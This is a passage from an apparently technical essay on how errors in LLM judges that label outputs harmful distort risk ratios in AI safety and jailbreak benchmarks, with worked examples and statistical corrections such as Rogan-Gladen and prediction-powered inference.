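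The most similar analysis in safety testing is in *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), which measures how many attack strategies an AI agent withstands before it assists with a harmful request. The paper uses a Cox model, a standard method for analysing the time until an event, to estimate how the language of the attack changes the chance of failure at each step. It treats each harmful request as its own stratum, so a language can't appear more dangerous merely because the requests made in it were easier to carry out. *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration mentions Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel methods in its guidance on adjusting drug trials for patients' characteristics. In those trials, however, random assignment has already made the groups comparable.

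## Validation studies of the judges that label outputs harmful

The calculations so far treat every label as correct. But another language model usually does the labelling, and its mistakes change the counts a_k and c_k used to compute the ratio. A validation study measures these mistakes by having people label a sample of the same responses.

### How a judge's errors change a ratio

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of harmful responses that it labels harmful. Its false-violating rate, F, is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmful. Medical papers usually report specificity, which is 1 − F. If a model's true harmful-output rate is p, the judge correctly flags a share Se × p of all responses and wrongly flags a share F × (1 − p). The observed rate is

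p* = Se × p + F × (1 − p) = F + (Se − F) × p

If F is zero, the observed rates are Se × p1 and Se × p0, and dividing one by the other cancels Se. A judge that misses half of each model's harmful responses therefore still gives the right ratio, apart from random error. False alarms, however, add a similar amount to both rates, which pulls the ratio towards 1.

The table shows how a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-violating rate would affect the results of the original privacy and weapons example. Each pair of rates lists the model under test first.

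| Category | True rates | True ratio | Observed rates | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 20%, 40% | 0.50 | 22.0%, 39.0% | 0.56 |
| Weapons | 2%, 4% | 0.50 | 6.7%, 8.4% | 0.80 |

The ratio for weapons is further off because nearly all the responses are harmless, so the judge has more chances to flag one wrongly. It flags 6.7% of responses from the model under test, and 4.9 of those percentage points are false alarms. The Mantel-Haenszel ratio over both categories is 0.61 instead of 0.50.

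The judge's errors also create heterogeneity that the models do not have. The homogeneity statistic Q would be about 1.3 with the original 2,000 responses, but about 12.6 with 20,000, above the threshold of 3.84. An analyst could then wrongly conclude that the new model had improved much more on privacy than on weapons. The errors distort the risk difference less. Subtracting the observed rates cancels the constant term F and leaves (Se − F)(p1 − p0), so both differences shrink by the same 15%.

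Epidemiologists face the same problem when they match records to identify deaths. Moore, Amin and colleagues (2014), in *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies*, calculate that the same error rates turn a true ratio of 2, from rates of 10% and 5%, into 1.46. At rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio falls to 1.83 even with 99% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. They recommend prioritizing specificity over sensitivity, especially for rare events. The simulations in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* support this advice for odds ratios. When both groups had the same sensitivity, missed cases alone made the estimates 1% to 3% too high. With 99% specificity, the estimates were 8% to 38% too high.

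### The Jailbreak Benchmark's judge

MLCommons tuned the judge for its Jailbreak Benchmark to miss few violating responses. Maple and colleagues validated it against human labels for 859 responses from 12 systems to 15 seed prompts altered by 10 attacks. Nine reviewers independently labelled 40 of the responses, with a reliability of 0.88 for the final verdict, and a single reviewer labelled the rest. The judge, an ensemble of language models, missed 16.4% of the violating responses and flagged 37.9% of the non-violating ones. Maple and colleagues chose it as the best balance among the candidates. Keeping misses low makes sense for screening a single system, where a missed harm is the more dangerous mistake. It suits a risk ratio less well, because false positives do not cancel when one model's rate is divided by another's.

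Maple and colleagues argue that the judge is still stable enough for relative grades, because comparing every system with a fixed reference should cancel part of the error that the systems share. They caution that the error may vary across attacks, hazards and systems and so may not cancel evenly. But false alarms would not cancel even if their rate were the same for every system. At the measured error rates, the judge would label 37.9% of outputs harmful for a system that never produced harmful output, and 83.6% for one that always did. No ratio could exceed 83.6 / 37.9 = 2.2, so no system could be graded Poor, which requires a ratio of 3. A system four times as likely as the reference to produce harm, with a true rate of 40% against 10%, would have an observed rate of 56.2% against 42.5%. Its ratio would be 1.32, which is graded Good.

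The benchmark's own results contradict these error rates. The observed violation rate under attack was 18.65%. A judge that flags 37.9% of harmless responses would flag about twice that many even if every response were harmless. The usual correction, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, trace to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, solves the formula above for the true rate:

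p = (p* − F) / (Se − F)

Here the formula gives (18.65 − 37.9) / (83.6 − 37.9), or −42%. For the unaltered prompts, which had an observed rate of 11.08%, it gives −59%. The result would be negative for every hazard, since the highest observed rate, 22.66%, is below 37.9%.

The false-violating rate must therefore have been much lower in the benchmark than in the validation set. If the judge flags harmful responses at least as often as harmless ones, its false-violating rate was at most 18.65% on average under attack and at most 1.56% on the unaltered prompts about violent crime. Random error is unlikely to explain such a large gap, even though the 859 responses came from only 15 seeds.

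More plausibly, the validation responses were harder to judge than the benchmark's. Suppose that three quarters of the harmless responses in the benchmark were plain refusals, which the judge never flagged, and that it flagged 37.9% of the rest. The false-violating rate would then be 9.5%, and the corrected rate under attack would be 12%. Other assumptions would give different corrected rates, so the published figures can't be corrected without human labels for a representative sample of the benchmark's responses.

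### Errors that differ between models

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each produce harmful output half the time and the judge labels about 80% of each system's responses correctly. Yet the observed rates are 46% and 60%, a ratio of 1.30. This would happen if the judge had a sensitivity of 76% and a false-violating rate of 16% for one system, but 90% and 30% for the other.

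When harm is rare, much smaller differences in the judge's error rates between models can distort the risk ratio. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 2% and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% for both, but its false-violating rate is 5% for the model under test and 1% for the reference. The observed rates are then 6.7% and 2.8%, so the model under test appears 2.4 times as harmful, and pooling across strata would not correct this error.

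A difference in how the models refuse could produce such a gap. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a way to make audio-language models refuse harmful requests, compared its judge with human annotators who did not know which model had written each response. Of 500 responses, the judge wrongly flagged 43 as harmful and missed 3 that were harmful. All 43 wrongly flagged responses began with a clear refusal and went on to related but harmless content, such as why the request was dangerous. A model trained to explain its refusals would therefore be wrongly flagged more often than one that refuses in a single sentence. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that judges also overrate responses that agree to help but provide nothing.

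*SARSteer* concludes that it underestimates its safety improvement because its judge overestimates risk. That follows only if the judge wrongly flags more outputs from the protected model than from the unprotected one. If it wrongly flags fewer, the paper overestimates the improvement.

Judges may also be biased for or against certain models. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* notes that judges tend to give higher grades to models from their own family and can favour longer responses. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often labelled a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error they rarely made with other models.

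Evaluators can avoid family bias by choosing a judge from outside the model families they are testing. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used a Claude model to label responses from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models. A second judge agreed with 95.2% of its labels for unsafe compliance, with a kappa of 0.67. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. These figures imply that each judge flagged about 8% of the responses, and that the other judge disagreed with roughly three in ten of those flags. High overall agreement can hide a lot of disagreement about the rare responses that determine the ratio. Two judges can also agree because they make the same mistake. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges can change their verdict when a response is paraphrased or translated,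 so error rates may also differ between languages.

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the AI Security Institute propose a way to look for such biases during an evaluation. *Skewed Score* uses a Bayesian regression to predict each score from its grader and the model that wrote the response. An additional term for each combination of grader and model shows whether a grader favours one model. The worked examples use simulated data, typically with two models each answering 50 questions, for 100 responses in total. In one example, two automated graders each appeared to favour the model from their own family, but the intervals overlapped, and Dubois and colleagues judged that a firm conclusion would need more data.

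With harmful-output labels, this method can find a grader-by-model effect even when the judge's error rates are the same for both models. Logistic regression, the usual choice for yes-or-no labels, compares odds ratios. For the weapons prompts above, where the error rates are the same, the odds ratio between the models is 0.49 by the true labels and 0.78 by the judge's, and the regression would treat that difference as a grader-by-model effect.

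In *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022) describe a regression that avoids the problem. Applied here, it would predict the judge's label from the human label, the model and the interaction between the two, giving a separate sensitivity and false-violating rate for each model. Goldstein and colleagues consider unequal error rates the most defensible default, since validation studies are usually too small to rule them out.

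### Correcting the rates before pooling

An evaluator can apply the correction to each model's rate in each category and put the corrected rates into the Mantel-Haenszel formula, Σ h_k p1k / Σ h_k p0k. If the judge has the same error rates for both models, the corrected ratio within a category is

(p1* − F) / (p0* − F)

Sensitivity cancels out of the formula, so the false-violating rate is the important quantity to measure. Sensitivity matters only if it varies between categories, because it then affects how much each category contributes to the sums. For the weapons prompts, the formula gives (6.7 − 5) / (8.4 − 5) = 0.50.

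Corrected rates can be negative by chance. With 200 weapons responses, the model under test would have a negative corrected rate about one time in eight, even if the evaluator knew F exactly. Replacing negative values with zero would bias the rates upwards. The Mantel-Haenszel method can include negative values in its sums, unlike a method that takes the logarithm of each category's ratio.

The corrected rate is also less precise. Lee and colleagues give its variance as

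[p*(1 − p*) / n + (1 − p)² F(1 − F) / m0 + p² Se(1 − Se) / m1] / (Se − F)²

where n is the number of responses that the judge labelled, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses in a separate human-labelled set. When harm is rare, p² is tiny, so most of the human labels should go to harmless responses. For the model under test on weapons prompts, the best split is about 36 harmless responses for every harmful one.

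Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 1,000 judged responses, 200 human labels, and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true rates. Intervals based on the judge's raw labels almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values, while the corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, the corrected intervals for six models had coverage of 95% to 99% and were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven judges tested there was accurate enough to give a more precise estimate than the human labels alone.

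Those results are for single rates. The table extends the calculation to the pooled ratio in the two-category example, for the judge with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-violating rate.

| Labels | Pooled ratio | Variance of log | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.50 | 0.0126 | 0.40–0.62 |
| Judge, uncorrected | 0.61 | 0.0121 | 0.49–0.75 |
| Corrected, error rates known exactly | 0.50 | 0.0243 | 0.37–0.68 |
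| Corrected, one set of error rates for both models | 0.50 | 0.0311 | 0.35–0.71 |
| Corrected, separate error rates for each model | 0.50 | 0.0806 | 0.29–0.87 |

The last two rows assume human labels for 200 harmless and 100 harmful responses, half from each model. The judge's mistakes nearly double the variance even when the evaluator knows the error rates exactly. Estimating one set of error rates for both models adds fairly little variance, because an error in the estimate of F moves both corrected rates in the same direction and partly cancels. Estimating separate error rates for each model removes this cancellation and raises the variance to more than six times its value with true labels. An evaluator who assumes shared error rates to get the narrower interval therefore needs evidence that the judge's error rates are the same for both models.

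Allowing the error rates to differ between categories reduces precision less. In this example, estimating a separate false-violating rate from 100 labelled harmless responses in each category gives the same precision as estimating one rate from all 200. But twelve hazards and two models would require 48 separate error rates, and harmful responses to label would be hard to find in the rarer categories.

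If the judge's errors depend on response length, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for short and long responses, correcting the harmful-output rate in each group, and then combining the groups. The evaluator should combine them within each prompt category before comparing the models. Stratifying the risk ratio by length could hide a real difference between the models, as stratifying by refusal does.

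### Human labels from the evaluation itself

The correction above assumes that error rates from the validation set also hold in the evaluation, which was not true of the Jailbreak Benchmark. Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, avoids this assumption by using human labels for a random sample of the evaluation's own responses. With harmful labels counted as 1 and harmless ones as 0, the basic estimate for one model in one category is

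corrected rate = judge's rate on all responses + average of (human label − judge's label) in the sample

If the judge flags 6.7% of 1,000 responses, and in a random sample of 100 the judge flags 7 and people flag 2, the corrected rate is 6.7% − 5% = 1.7%. The sample has to be random because, as Lee and colleagues show, this estimate becomes biased when the share of harmful responses differs between the labelled set and the evaluation. The Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid in that case if the judge's error rates have not changed, so it is better suited to an existing validation set.

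Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, built the method into a software package called evalstats. He ran nine corrected significance tests on 2,046 simulated scenarios each, with 200 datasets per scenario and no true difference between conditions. Their false-positive rates stayed close to 5%. Uncorrected tests had much higher rates, even when the judge agreed well with people. With yes-or-no labels and a kappa of 0.81, the rate was about 37%. The judge's error rates must have differed between conditions, because equal error rates would have produced equal observed rates when the true rates were equal.

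Arawjo also found a false positive in real data, a set of 860 student essays on four topics. The average score from six judges agreed with human scores with a kappa of 0.66. A test on the judges' scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but a test on the human scores for all the essays found no significant difference (p = 0.47). A corrected test using 30 human labels per topic also found no significant difference (p = 0.31).

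He recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, and evalstats gives no corrected results with fewer than 15. Rare harms need far more labels, because if 2% of responses are harmful, a random sample of 30 has a 55% chance of containing no harmful response.

A judge is also less useful when harm is rare. If people label m of N responses, Arawjo estimates that adding the judge's labels makes them worth

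m / [1 − ρ²(1 − m/N)]

human labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. He considers a judge worthwhile when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below about 0.2. For the judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-violating rate of 5%, ρ² is 0.67 when the true rate is 20% but only 0.23 when it is 2%. With 100 human labels among 1,000 responses, the judge makes them worth about 254 labels on the model under test's privacy prompts and about 126 on its weapons prompts.

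The package does not yet support stratified designs, so an evaluator would have to calculate the corrected rates for each category, put them into the Mantel-Haenszel sums, and bootstrap an interval, keeping each response's human and judge labels together.
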